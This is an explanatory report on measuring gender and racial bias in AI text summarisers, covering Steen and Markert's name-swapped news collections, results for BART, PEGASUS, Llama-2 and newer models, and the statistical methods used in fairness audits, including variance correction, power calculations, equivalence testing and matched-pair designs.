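Steen and Markert avoided the problem by changing the articles. They started with newswire stories from the Wall Street Journal and the Xinhua news agency in OntoNotes, a collection in which human annotators have marked every name and every later reference to the same person, so they could change each person's gender consistently. Software that links pronouns to names could have done the marking, but it can have gender biases. For a similar reason, they didn't use articles written by a language model.

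The researchers gave each person a new first name from a list of popular names in the 1990 US census, kept the surname, and changed pronouns and titles to match. They produced two collections this way, each with 20 versions of each of 683 articles, or 13,660 texts per collection.

In the first collection, half the people in each text are men and half are women, so men and women compete for space in the same summary. The researchers made the texts in pairs, with everyone who is a man in one appearing as a woman in the other, so neither gender is more prominent on average. These two features make the collection suitable for measuring inclusion bias and hallucination bias.

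In the second collection, everyone in a text has the same gender, and each article has as many all-male versions as all-female ones. If the summaries of the two kinds of version differ consistently, gender must be the cause. The researchers use single-gender texts because in a mixed text it would be hard to tell whose gender had caused a difference.

### Scoring people instead of words

Word lists miss anyone whom a summary mentions only by name. With the new collections, Steen and Markert could instead check whether each person in the article appears in the summary. Their inclusion score compares the odds of being mentioned:

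score = [ p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁) ] ÷ [ p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂) ] − 1

Here p₁ is the share of the more often included group that appears in the summary, and p₂ is the share for the other group. Suppose a summariser mentions 40% of the men and 35% of the women. The men's odds are 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.667 and the women's are 0.35 ÷ 0.65 = 0.538. The ratio is 1.24, so the score is 0.24. With more than two groups, the score uses the pair with the largest ratio.

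The score uses odds so that summarisers that mention many people can be compared with those that mention few. A score of zero means that both groups have the same odds. Because the larger odds always go on top, the score can't be negative and doesn't show which group the summariser favours. Even an unbiased summariser will therefore usually score slightly above zero by chance.

The researchers also use total variation distance to measure hallucination bias. They take everyone whom the summaries name but the sources do not, and compare the gender split with equal shares, because the sources have no corresponding group to compare it with. With two genders, the score is the distance of the male share from one half, so the maximum is 0.5.

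The score depends only on the mix of invented people, not their number. A summariser that invents one man across ten thousand summaries scores 0.5, while one that invents a thousand men and a thousand women scores 0.

To determine an invented person's gender, the researchers looked for a Wikipedia article with exactly that name and counted the pronouns in it. If there was none, they used census data on first names. They checked the name matching by hand in 140 summaries, where the method had matched 208 people to a summary, and found only 2 wrong matches. Of the 40 names the method had classified as invented, 13 were errors, but most of these had no effect because only 2 had received a gender.

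Distinguishability covers differences that the other measures could miss, such as how a summary describes someone. The researchers first replace names with placeholders and pronouns with forms of "they". For each summary, they then calculate its average similarity to the other summaries of the same article with the same gender, and to those with the opposite gender. If the first average is higher, the summary counts as distinguishable:

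score = 2 × (share of summaries that are distinguishable) − 1

Guessing would be right half the time and give a score of 0. A score of 0.24 means that 62% of the summaries were distinguishable. The researchers measured similarity with both word counts and sentence embeddings, and the results were close. A high score is not in itself evidence of harm, since some differences could be grammatical or trivial.

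### Checking that the method works

A low score is evidence of low bias only if the method can detect bias. To test this, Steen and Markert told one of their models, Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, to put "a particular focus on the women mentioned in the text". Its word-list score rose from 0.07 to 0.42 and its inclusion score from 0.04 to 0.71. A summariser that mentioned 50% of the women and 37% of the men would have an inclusion score of 0.71. The test shows that the method detects strong, deliberate bias, but not how well it detects subtle bias.

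The edited articles could also have been so unnatural that the models summarised them badly. GPT-3.5 rated the relevance of summaries of edited and original articles on a five-point scale. Summaries of the edited articles scored at most 0.13 points lower for six of the seven models, but 0.35 points lower for the smallest Llama-2. The researchers consider these differences minor because they are smaller than the standard deviation of the ratings. This test is lenient because each average comes from hundreds of summaries, and the smallest Llama-2 probably did handle the edited articles somewhat worse.

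Some gendered words, such as "chairman", stayed unchanged in the edited articles. When the researchers corrected these by hand in 100 articles, the bias scores did not change significantly.

### Results for BART, PEGASUS and Llama-2

The study tested versions of BART and PEGASUS fine-tuned on each of the two news collections, and three sizes of Llama-2 chat, all of which are now old models. The last column is calculated here from the counts of invented men and women, which include repeated mentions of the same name.

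| Model | Word lists | Inclusion | Distinguishability (embeddings) | Invented men | Invented women | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 238 | 29 | 89% |
| BART, XSum | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 1,465 | 212 | 87% |
| PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 170 | 24 | 88% |
| PEGASUS, XSum | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 662 | 153 | 81% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 290 | 32 | 90% |
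| Llama-2 13B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 545 | 35 | 94% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 259 | 26 | 91% |

The seven models showed almost no inclusion bias. The highest score, 0.04, is what a summariser would get if it mentioned 40% of one gender and 39% of the other. The 95% confidence interval for BART trained on XSum reached 0.11, which would correspond to 40% and 37.5%, but a strong preference for men or women is very unlikely in any of the models.

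This may be partly because news is easy to summarise. The most important facts usually come first, so a summariser can do well by relying on the opening sentences, whoever appears in them. Steen and Markert warn that bias could be greater where choosing content is harder, such as when a summariser has to combine several documents.

Between 81% and 94% of the invented people, however, were men. Many of those invented by BART and PEGASUS were CNN or BBC contributors, whom the models credited with writing the article. These names come from the training data, where such people had written many of the articles. BART trained on XSum named one journalist, Farai Sevenzo, 352 times and George W. Bush 315 times, so two names account for almost half of its invented men. The proportions are therefore less certain than the totals suggest. For PEGASUS trained on CNN/DailyMail, the confidence interval runs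 from 64% to 100% men.

Most of the names Llama-2 hallucinated belonged to politicians from the period of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Erich Honecker. Often the model had restored a real name that the researchers had changed, or had added a first name where the article gave only a surname. The same kind of conflict between training and source led BART to change people's nationalities. But the experiment is partly responsible for these errors, because restoring Gorbachev's first name would be correct if the researchers hadn't changed it in the article.

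To test this, the researchers replaced the surnames as well, so that the articles no longer referred to real people. Men still made up between 77% and 94% of the invented people for BART and PEGASUS, and between 82% and 93% for Llama-2. The largest change was for Llama-2 13B, where the male share fell from 94% to 82%. Restored names therefore accounted for some of the imbalance, but most of it remained.

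The versions of BART had the highest distinguishability scores. Steen and Markert found little sign that this reflected a difference in quality between summaries about men and women, so they read the articles with the most distinguishable summaries. BART trained on XSum sometimes highlighted a woman's gender when she was appointed to a senior position. For example, it described Melissa Levin as the first female executive of her company, which the article did not say. The summary of the male version of the article did not mention gender.

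Across the model's summaries, "first woman" appeared 12 times and "first female" 11 times, while "first man" appeared once and "first male" never. If all 23 came from all-female versions, they affected about one in 300 of those summaries. The wording is rare, but it is nearly always applied to women, and it presents a woman in a senior position as an exception. Neither the inclusion score nor the hallucination score would have detected this pattern, because the woman is in the article and the summary adds no new person. The other models showed nothing similar.

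### Race

Steen and Markert repeated the inclusion and distinguishability tests with names that Americans associate with Black or white people. They changed surnames as well as first names, since both can indicate race, and assigned gender at random. They did not measure hallucination bias, because that would have required a program that guesses people's race from their names.

Six of the seven models had inclusion scores between 0.01 and 0.04, while BART trained on XSum scored 0.17 (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). It favoured people with Black-associated names, by about as much as a summariser that mentioned 40% of them and 36% of people with white-associated names. The researchers had few names for this test, so a few unusual ones could have had a large influence. Distinguishability followed the same pattern as for gender, ranging from 0.10 to 0.21 for BART and PEGASUS with embeddings,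 and from 0.02 to 0.03 for Llama-2. Results were similar when the researchers varied race and gender together.

### A contrary finding

Brown and Shokri (2023) found in *How (Un)Fair is Text Summarization?* that summarisers over-represented men. The study used articles generated by GPT-2, an early language model, and measured gender with word embeddings.

Steen and Markert reply that their own articles are less likely to cause a false alarm, because articles written by a language model may already link gender with content. They also suggest that the summariser may have hallucinated the extra men. The two findings would then be compatible, since a summariser could choose fairly among the people in an article and still invent more men than women.

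The first part of the reply is stronger than the second. The simulation shows that a link between gender and topic can make a neutral program look biased, and GPT-2's articles could well have such a link. Invented men are a plausible explanation for a model like BART trained on XSum, which named about one invented person for every eight texts. For BART trained on CNN/DailyMail, the rate was about one in fifty, too low to change the overall balance much. Swapping the genders in Brown and Shokri's own articles would be a better way to settle the disagreement.

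### Newer models

Mekky and colleagues ran these gender tests on eight newer models in 2025. They asked for one-sentence summaries and used one male and one female version of each article instead of 20 versions. The last column, calculated for this report, converts the hallucination score into the share of invented people who had the more common gender.

| Model | Word lists | Inclusion | Hallucination | Share of the more common gender |
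|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.500 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.126 | 0.056 | 0.375 | 88% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.450 | 95% |
| o4-mini | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.314 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.289 | 79% |
| LLaMA 1B | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.379 | 88% |
| LLaMA 3B | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.259 | 76% |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.421 | 92% |

Inclusion bias is still low. Even o4-mini's score of 0.088 corresponds to mentioning 40% of one gender and 38% of the other. The study gives no confidence intervals, but they would probably be wider than those for the older models, which had ten times as many versions of each article. GPT-4.1's word-list score of 0.126 is higher than any in the earlier study and deserves a closer look, especially as the score doesn't show whether the extra words were male or female.

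The hallucination scores look as bad as before, and Claude 4's is the maximum possible. The score doesn't measure how often a model invents people, though Mekky and colleagues take Claude 4's as a sign that the model is less reliable about facts. GPT-4.1's 0.375 could mean that seven of eight invented people were men, or 700 of 800, and the study does not report the counts. If Claude 4 invented only five people, and each had an 80% chance of being a man, all five would be men about a third of the time.

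This also affects the overall fairness scores given earlier, such as Claude 4's 0.43. Each score averages a model's results on the three tests, which the researchers first rescaled relative to the other seven models so that an average model scores about 0.5. Claude 4 had the best word-list score. With an average hallucination score, its overall result would have been about 0.54, the same as GPT-4.1-mini's. Its low ranking could therefore depend on a few names. GPT-4.1's low ranking does not, because its hallucination score was already average.

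## Small groups, variable scores and false disparities

If Claude 4 invented only five people, all five could have been men by chance. Chance also affects average quality scores, because each group's average comes from a limited number of summaries, and a different set would give a slightly different average. This variation, called sampling error, can create an apparent disparity between groups that the summariser serves equally well, or hide a real one.

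### How uncertain an average is

The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of the sampling error. For an average of n independent scores, it is:

SE = s ÷ √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how widely they spread around their average. If each summary either passes or fails, s is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. Doubling s doubles the standard error, and halving the standard error takes four times as many summaries. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed average, and about 95% of such intervals contain the true average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) defines the true average by treating the test items as a random draw from a much larger set of possible items.

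Small groups can produce large false disparities. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, simulated a classifier that got 10% of cases wrong in both a group of 10 people and a group of 990. The true difference in false positive rates was zero. In the middle 90% of simulations, the observed difference ranged from −11.5 to 18.8 percentage points. An auditor who ran the test once could have found apparent bias against either group.

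### Equal averages, unequal spread

Two groups can have the same average score but different spreads, for example if a summariser handles most sources about one group very well and a few very badly. Suppose both groups average 0.80, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.15. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 9% of the second group's summaries score below 0.60, compared with almost none of the first group's. Comparing averages would miss this, so an auditor should also compare how often each group's summaries score very low.

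Unequal spread can also make a test of the averages misleading. The standard error of the difference between two groups is:

SE of difference = √(s₁² ÷ n₁ + s₂² ÷ n₂)

The classic t-test assumes that both groups have the same spread and estimates it from all the scores together, so the larger group mostly determines the estimate. With 1,000 summaries from the first group and 50 from the second, whose scores vary more, the classic test puts the standard error at about 0.008, when it is really 0.021. It would report a significant difference about 43% of the time instead of the intended 5%, even though the true averages are equal. Welch's t-test avoids this by estimating each group's spread separately. If the smaller group had the narrower spread, the classic test would overestimate the standard error and miss real gaps.

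### Why equal groups look unequal

Auditors comparing many groups often want a single number for how much quality varies between them. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the usual measures overestimate this variation on average.

Suppose there are K groups, and group k has a true average μ_k and an observed average Y_k. The difference between the two is sampling error, which averages zero and has standard error σ_k. The errors of different groups are independent. The observed variance between groups is:

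V(Y) = Σ(Y_k − Ȳ)² ÷ (K − 1)

Expanding the sum of squares gives:

Σ(Y_k − Ȳ)² = ΣY_k² − KȲ²

The expected value of a squared quantity is its mean squared plus its variance. The expected value of Y_k² is therefore μ_k² + σ_k². The overall mean Ȳ has variance Σσ_k² ÷ K², so the expected value of Ȳ² is μ̄² + Σσ_k² ÷ K². Substituting both gives:

E[Σ(Y_k − Ȳ)²] = Σ(μ_k − μ̄)² + Σσ_k² − Σσ_k² ÷ K

The last two terms add up to (K − 1) ÷ K times Σσ_k². Dividing everything by K − 1 gives the result:

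E[V(Y)] = V(μ) + (1 ÷ K) · Σσ_k²

On average, the observed variance between groups equals the true variance plus the mean squared standard error. Errors in either direction push the groups apart, so they don't cancel out.

Suppose an auditor tests five groups of different sizes, and the true pass rate is 80% in all of them. The squared standard error of each group's measured pass rate is 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n, where n is the group's size.

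| Summaries | Squared standard error | Standard error | One possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00016 | 1.3 points | 80% |
| 500 | 0.00032 | 1.8 points | 81% |
| 200 | 0.00080 | 2.8 points | 78% |
| 50 | 0.00320 | 5.7 points | 84% |
| 20 | 0.00800 | 8.9 points | 70% |

The mean squared standard error is 0.0025, and the two smallest groups account for 90% of it. Its square root is 0.05, so the pass rates appear to have a standard deviation of about 5 points between groups when the true figure is zero. In the possible result in the last column, the standard deviation is 5.3 points, and the group with 20 summaries appears to get by far the worst service.

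Other measures have the same upward bias. In this example, the expected gap between the best and worst groups is about 11 points. The average distance from the overall mean is about 3 points, because absolute values prevent positive and negative errors from cancelling. With only two groups, the absolute gap averages about 0.8 times the standard error of the difference when the true gap is zero. A signed gap between two groups chosen in advance, such as women's average minus men's, does not have this bias.

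Lum and colleagues used simulations to test six measures of disparity between groups, including the largest gap, the ratio of best to worst, and the generalised entropy index, which economists use to measure inequality. They split 5,000 people into equal groups, varying the number of groups from 5 to 150. All six measures came out too high, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. An audit that compares 5 age groups and 40 nationalities could therefore find more disparity by nationality even if the true variation were identical.

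### Correcting the variance

Since the expected error in the variance is known, an auditor can subtract an estimate of it:

corrected variance = V(Y) − (1 ÷ K) · Σσ̂_k²

Here σ̂_k is the estimated standard error for group k. Statisticians have used this correction since the 1950s, mainly to compare the results of different studies. In the possible result above, the observed variance is 0.0028 and the mean squared standard error, estimated from the observed pass rates, is 0.0029, so the corrected variance is slightly below zero. Lum and colleagues set negative values to zero, since a true variance can't be negative, but this makes the estimate slightly too high on average when the groups are equal. The correction also depends on good estimates of the standard errors, which very small groups may not provide. For example, if all 20 summaries in a group pass, its estimated standard error is zero.

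An auditor also needs a confidence interval for the variance. A common way to get one is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the observed data, with replacement, and recalculates the variance. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated values form a 95% confidence interval.

The ordinary bootstrap fails here because it adds sampling error a second time. The observed pass rates already differ from the true ones by chance, and each new sample then differs by chance from the observed rates. For a pass rate, the total sampling variance in a bootstrap sample is:

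Var(Y\*_k) = 2μ_k(1 − μ_k) ÷ n_k − μ_k(1 − μ_k) ÷ n_k²

This is almost twice the original σ_k². In the five-group example, the bootstrap results would centre on a standard deviation of about 7 points instead of 5. Subtracting the correction once removes only about half of the excess variance. The double correction therefore replaces μ_k in this formula with the group's pass rate in each bootstrap sample, averages the result over the groups, and subtracts that average from the sample's variance.

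Lum and colleagues tested the three versions on 5,000 people in 100 groups, with 1,000 repetitions. The groups either had 50 people each or ranged from 10 to 90. The groups' true performance was either 0.8 for all or spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. A good 95% interval contains the true variance about 95% of the time.

| Scenario | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
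| Equal sizes, equal performance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal performance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all the groups were equal, the uncorrected interval never included the true value. The simulation is a demanding test, because 100 groups of about 50 people contain a lot of sampling error. An audit of two large groups would need much less correction. The simulation also doesn't show how well the double correction works for the five or ten groups that a summarisation audit might compare.

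The correction can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult income dataset, census records of 48,842 people, to predict who earned more than $50,000. They compared the true positive rate, the share of high earners whom the classifier identified, across five racial groups and eight age groups. The smallest racial group made up 0.9% of the test data and the smallest age group 0.1%. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested clear disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The classifier may still treat the groups differently, but these data aren't enough to establish that.

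### Averages of quality scores

Lum and colleagues worked with proportions, but the derivation doesn't depend on them. For average quality scores, the squared standard error is the group's own score variance divided by its size:

corrected variance = V(Y) − (1 ÷ K) · Σ(s_k² ÷ n_k)

A group with widely spread scores needs a larger correction than an equally large group with consistent scores. The double correction subtracts (2 − 1 ÷ n_k) · s_k² ÷ n_k for each group. The researchers tested only the version for proportions, so an auditor should first try the version for scores on simulated data with group sizes and spreads similar to those in the audit.

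The formula also assumes that the groups' errors are independent. If an auditor makes a version of every source for each group, an unusually difficult source lowers every group's average. These shared errors don't create gaps between groups, so subtracting the full mean squared standard error would remove too much. The right amount to subtract is that mean minus the average covariance between the groups' errors.

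### How many summaries an audit needs

An audit's power is the probability that it detects a real gap of a given size. For two equally large groups with the same spread, the number of summaries needed per group is:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² · s² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the smallest gap worth detecting, z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. With a standard deviation of 0.10, detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 393 summaries per group. If one group is scarce, adding summaries from the other reduces the number needed from the scarce group, but never below 197.

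Smaller audits miss gaps and also overestimate the ones they detect. With 50 summaries per group, an audit would detect a true gap of 0.02 only about 17% of the time. The observed gap would have to exceed 0.039 to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would be about twice the true gap or more.

Pass-or-fail scores usually need larger samples. Telling an 80% pass rate from a 75% one takes about 1,090 summaries per group.

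Matched pairs can reduce the numbers considerably. The auditor calculates the difference within each pair, so anything that makes a source easy or hard for both versions cancels out. If the two scores have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs is:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² · s²(1 − ρ) ÷ δ²

Detecting the same gap of 0.02 takes about 40 pairs if the correlation is 0.9 and 197 if it is 0.5, so it is worth estimating the correlation in a small pilot first.

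### Repeated summaries and shared judges

These calculations assume that every summary, or every pair, is independent. Ten summaries of the same article aren't, since they share its difficulties. If each source has m summaries whose scores have a correlation of ρ, the squared standard error grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose an auditor generates ten summaries for each of 40 articles, and the scores for the same article correlate at 0.6. The correlation reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 6.4, so the 400 summaries give about as much information as 63 independent ones. Miller found a similar effect in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the standard error was three times as large once the calculation allowed for shared passages.

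A bootstrap should therefore resample whole sources along with all their summaries. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples each question with its paraphrases. The choice of what to resample can greatly change the interval. For the share of men among the people that PEGASUS invented, Steen and Markert resampled the original articles and got an interval of 64% to 100%. Resampling only the edited versions of each article gave about 85% to 90%. Only the wider interval accounts for how the share might vary with new articles.

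Generating several summaries of each text still helps somewhat, because it averages out some of the model's randomness. In an example by Miller, two answers per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Making the model always choose its most likely next word isn't a good substitute, because although the repeated answers become identical, the differences in score between questions can grow. In one of Miller's examples, the variance between questions triples.

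Language-model judges add another source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the result, and disagreements about particular responses for another 17%. Testing more responses with one judge can't remove the error that comes from differences between judges. Across two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

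If a judge scores every group's summaries too low by the same amount, the gap between groups doesn't change. But if it marks down summaries about one group more than the others, its bias looks like a disparity in the summariser. Scoring more summaries makes the estimated gap more precise but doesn't remove this bias. Using several judges can reveal it, unless they all share it.

### Many comparisons

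At a 5% significance level, one test in twenty gives a false alarm when there is no real difference. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests of this kind has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Comparing ten groups in pairs takes 45 tests, which would produce about two false alarms on average even if all the groups were equal.

Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05 ÷ m, the next with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by m, and flags the groups with p-values up to that point.

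If an auditor checks 40 groups to decide which need a closer look, a few false alarms are acceptable and Benjamini–Hochberg is the better choice. Holm's method is better suited to an audit in which the auditor will accuse a developer of treating a particular group badly. Either correction has to count every comparison the auditor made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, enforces this by correcting for all pairwise comparisons, including any the user might not have reported.

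The groups in an audit often overlap. Black women, for example, count among both Black people and women. According to *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with bootstrap p-values remains valid in large samples for overlapping groups if the outcomes are binary, such as pass or fail. For other scores, the proof covers only groups that don't overlap.

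### Intersectional groups

Combining attributes such as race, age and gender quickly produces tiny groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. The test set contains 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those 620 are Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender, nearly half have fewer than 25 patients.

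Auditors often drop small groups or merge them into "other", which prevents some false disparities. In Narla (2026), *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, a method for reducing gaps between groups failed in 5 of 14 cases with large initial gaps. All five succeeded when Narla either required a minimum group size or set the method's thresholds on separate data. But an audit that leaves out small groups can never find harm to them.

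Choi and colleagues recommend bootstrapping when an auditor can't collect more data, but *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small groups. For example, if all ten summaries in a group pass, every bootstrap sample also has a 100% pass rate, so the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval, a formula for proportions, gives 72% to 100%. Choi and colleagues also recommend a method based on the Wilson interval for differences between proportions.

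An alternative is to use information from the other groups. Partial pooling moves each group's average towards the overall average, and moves uncertain averages further. One version, known as empirical Bayes, uses this formula:

estimate = overall average + [τ² ÷ (τ² + σ_k²)] · (group average − overall average)

Here τ² is an estimate of the true variance between groups, which Lum and colleagues' correction also estimates. Suppose the overall pass rate is 80%, the true standard deviation between groups is 3 points, and two groups each have an observed pass rate of 70%. The estimated pass rate is 71.5% for a group with 1,000 summaries, but 79% for a group with 20.

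Herlihy and colleagues tested this method, the related James–Stein method and their own structured regression on repeated samples of the diabetes data. All three were much more accurate than separate group averages, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression predicts each group's result from its race, age and gender, with an extra term for each combination. A penalty keeps these terms small unless the data support them. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and contained the true value about as often as they should.

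Pooling improves accuracy on average, but it can hide a real disparity. If the true pass rate in the group of 20 were 60%, the formula above would give an estimate of about 78% on average. An auditor should therefore report the original averages and group sizes with the pooled estimates. Herlihy and colleagues also assume the same spread in every group when they estimate the standard errors, which would be a poor choice if a small group's scores vary much more than those of other groups.

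### No significant difference is not equality

A non-significant result may mean that the groups are equal or that the audit was too small to detect a difference. Using significance tests to certify fairness also encourages small audits, because the easiest way to pass is to test very few summaries.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend equivalence testing, which requires positive evidence that the gap is small. The auditor first chooses a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap. Two one-sided tests, one for each direction of the gap, then check that the true gap is within the tolerance. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the tolerance. Their possible verdicts are pass, fail and insufficient information. The examples below use a tolerance of 0.02 and scores with a standard deviation of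 0.10, and an audit fails if the whole interval lies outside the tolerance.

| Summaries per group | Observed gap | Significant at 5%? | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | No | −0.018 to 0.028 | Insufficient information |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | No | −0.002 to 0.012 | Pass |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | Yes | 0.003 to 0.007 | Pass |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | Yes | 0.028 to 0.042 | Fail |

The observed gap is the same in the first three audits. It is not statistically significant in the first two, although only the second gives good evidence that the gap is small. It is significant in the third, even though it is well within the tolerance.

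An equivalence test needs slightly more data than a significance test. With these figures, about 429 summaries per group give an 80% chance of passing if the true gap is zero. If the true gap is close to the tolerance, the number of summaries needed is far higher.

The right tolerance depends on the harm a gap would do, so statistics can't determine it. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) distinguish between certifying a violation, where the priority is to avoid false accusations, and screening for problems, where the priority is to avoid missing any. The same uncertain result could reasonably lead to no formal finding in certification and to further testing in screening.

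### Steen and Markert's quality gaps

Several of these problems can occur together, as in Steen and Markert's comparison of summary quality. They again used GPT-3.5's five-point relevance ratings, but to compare versions of each article in which everyone belonged to a single group. For each of the seven models, they reported the absolute gap by gender and by race, with bootstrap intervals. They concluded that quality did not differ by gender and did not differ significantly by race.

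Three of the 14 intervals nevertheless exclude zero. This alone is weak evidence of a disparity, because an absolute gap can't be negative and its bootstrap interval can therefore stay above zero even when the groups are equal. The last column of the table below estimates the intervals for signed gaps, assuming the bootstrap differences are normally distributed.

| Model and comparison | Higher average | Absolute gap | Published interval | Approximate signed interval |
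|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART XSum, gender | Women | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| BART XSum, race | White | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Llama-2 7B, race | White | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.27 | −0.09 to 0.27 |
| Llama-2 7B, gender | Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.20 | −0.17 to 0.17 |

For Llama-2 7B and race, the signed interval easily includes zero, so the published lower limit results from taking absolute values. BART's gender gap is borderline. Its racial gap has a p-value of about 0.02, which would be significant on its own but not after correcting for 14 comparisons, since Holm's method would require a p-value below 0.004. Steen and Markert's conclusion about significance therefore holds, although their intervals don't establish it.

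Equality is a stronger claim, and the evidence for it varies by model. Llama-2 7B had identical averages for men and women, but the true gap could be as large as 0.17 in either direction. BART's racial gap is worth testing on a larger sample, particularly because it also had the study's only notable racial inclusion bias.

The two larger Llama-2 models have the narrowest intervals, which put the gaps at 0.03 or less. But GPT-3.5 gave nearly all of these models' summaries the top score of five, so its scores can't reveal much about which group gets the better summaries.

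## Audits that change only a person's group

A matched-pair audit gives a summariser two versions of the same source that differ only in markers of a person's group, such as a name or pronouns. If the summaries differ consistently, the markers must be the cause. The method comes from labour economics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes how CVs with white-sounding names received more replies from employers than otherwise identical CVs with Black-sounding names.

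Steen and Markert built their news collections on this principle. Comparing matched pairs usually takes far fewer summaries than comparing separate groups. Other researchers have since used matched pairs to audit summaries of care records, CVs and short texts like those in phone notifications.

### The procedure

The auditor starts with sources like those the summariser will handle, and leaves out any that would stop making sense after a swap. A note about a mastectomy, for example, doesn't describe a comparable situation if the patient becomes a man. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models rank emergency patients by urgency, left 22 case descriptions unpaired because of such problems. The audit can't detect bias in the excluded cases, which may be the ones where gender matters most.

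The next step is to swap the markers, which a program can do with a fixed list of words. Some words have more than one counterpart. "Her" can correspond to "him" or "his", so the program in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses the neighbouring words to choose. It leaves quotations and phrases such as "White House" unchanged. But it also leaves names unchanged, and it swaps the gender of everyone in the text, including people the audit isn't about. A language model can handle names and work out who each pronoun refers to, but it may also make unrequested changes.

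The auditor has to compare the two versions and read some of them to check that the swapped text is still plausible. It also helps to run the scoring tool on the sources themselves, to check that it doesn't score one version higher than the other.

The summariser then processes each version several times, because a model can write different summaries of the same text. This can happen even at temperature 0, where a model is supposed to always choose its most likely next word. *EQUITRIAGE* therefore measured how much the output varied between identical runs.

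Finally, the auditor scores the summaries and compares them within pairs. With n sources, the average effect of the swap is:

effect = (1 ÷ n) · Σ [ q(source i, version A) − q(source i, version B) ]

Here q is the average score of one version's summaries. Auditors should usually mask names and pronouns before scoring. Flesch reading ease, for example, depends partly on the number of syllables per word. In a 100-word summary, changing one mention of "Beth" to "Latoya" and nothing else lowers the score by about 1.7 points.

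### What a swap can and can't identify

The strictest standard for a matched pair is counterfactual fairness, which requires every possible output to be equally likely for both versions of the source text. Auditors can't check every possible summary, so they compare features such as sentiment or the number of health problems mentioned. Summaries that match on those features can still differ on others.

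A difference in a model's output also has to be compared with a baseline, because language models react to changes unrelated to a person's group. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it gave a different answer to 14.1%. They then re-examined an earlier study of treatment decisions, which had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and to the style of the text. With paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were still significant.

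The problem is most serious for measures that count a change in either direction as bias, because random reactions to small edits mostly cancel out only when effects are averaged. Some bias remains after comparison with the baseline. Yang and colleagues still found a clear directional gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

Names cause a different problem because they indicate more than one thing about a person. *AgentFairBench* (2026) gave four models 30 names with no other information. All four identified the intended race every time. One also rated 93% of the Black-coded names as lower in social status, while another rated none that way. If a model summarises a CV differently when the name at the top is Lakisha instead of Emily, it may be reacting to race, class or how familiar the name is.

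Names also suggest a person's age, because names go in and out of fashion. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between pairs of first names to fill a gap in a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, gender affected the choice most, followed by age, the name's popularity and race. An audit that compares older white names with newer Black names could therefore mistake an age effect for a racial one.

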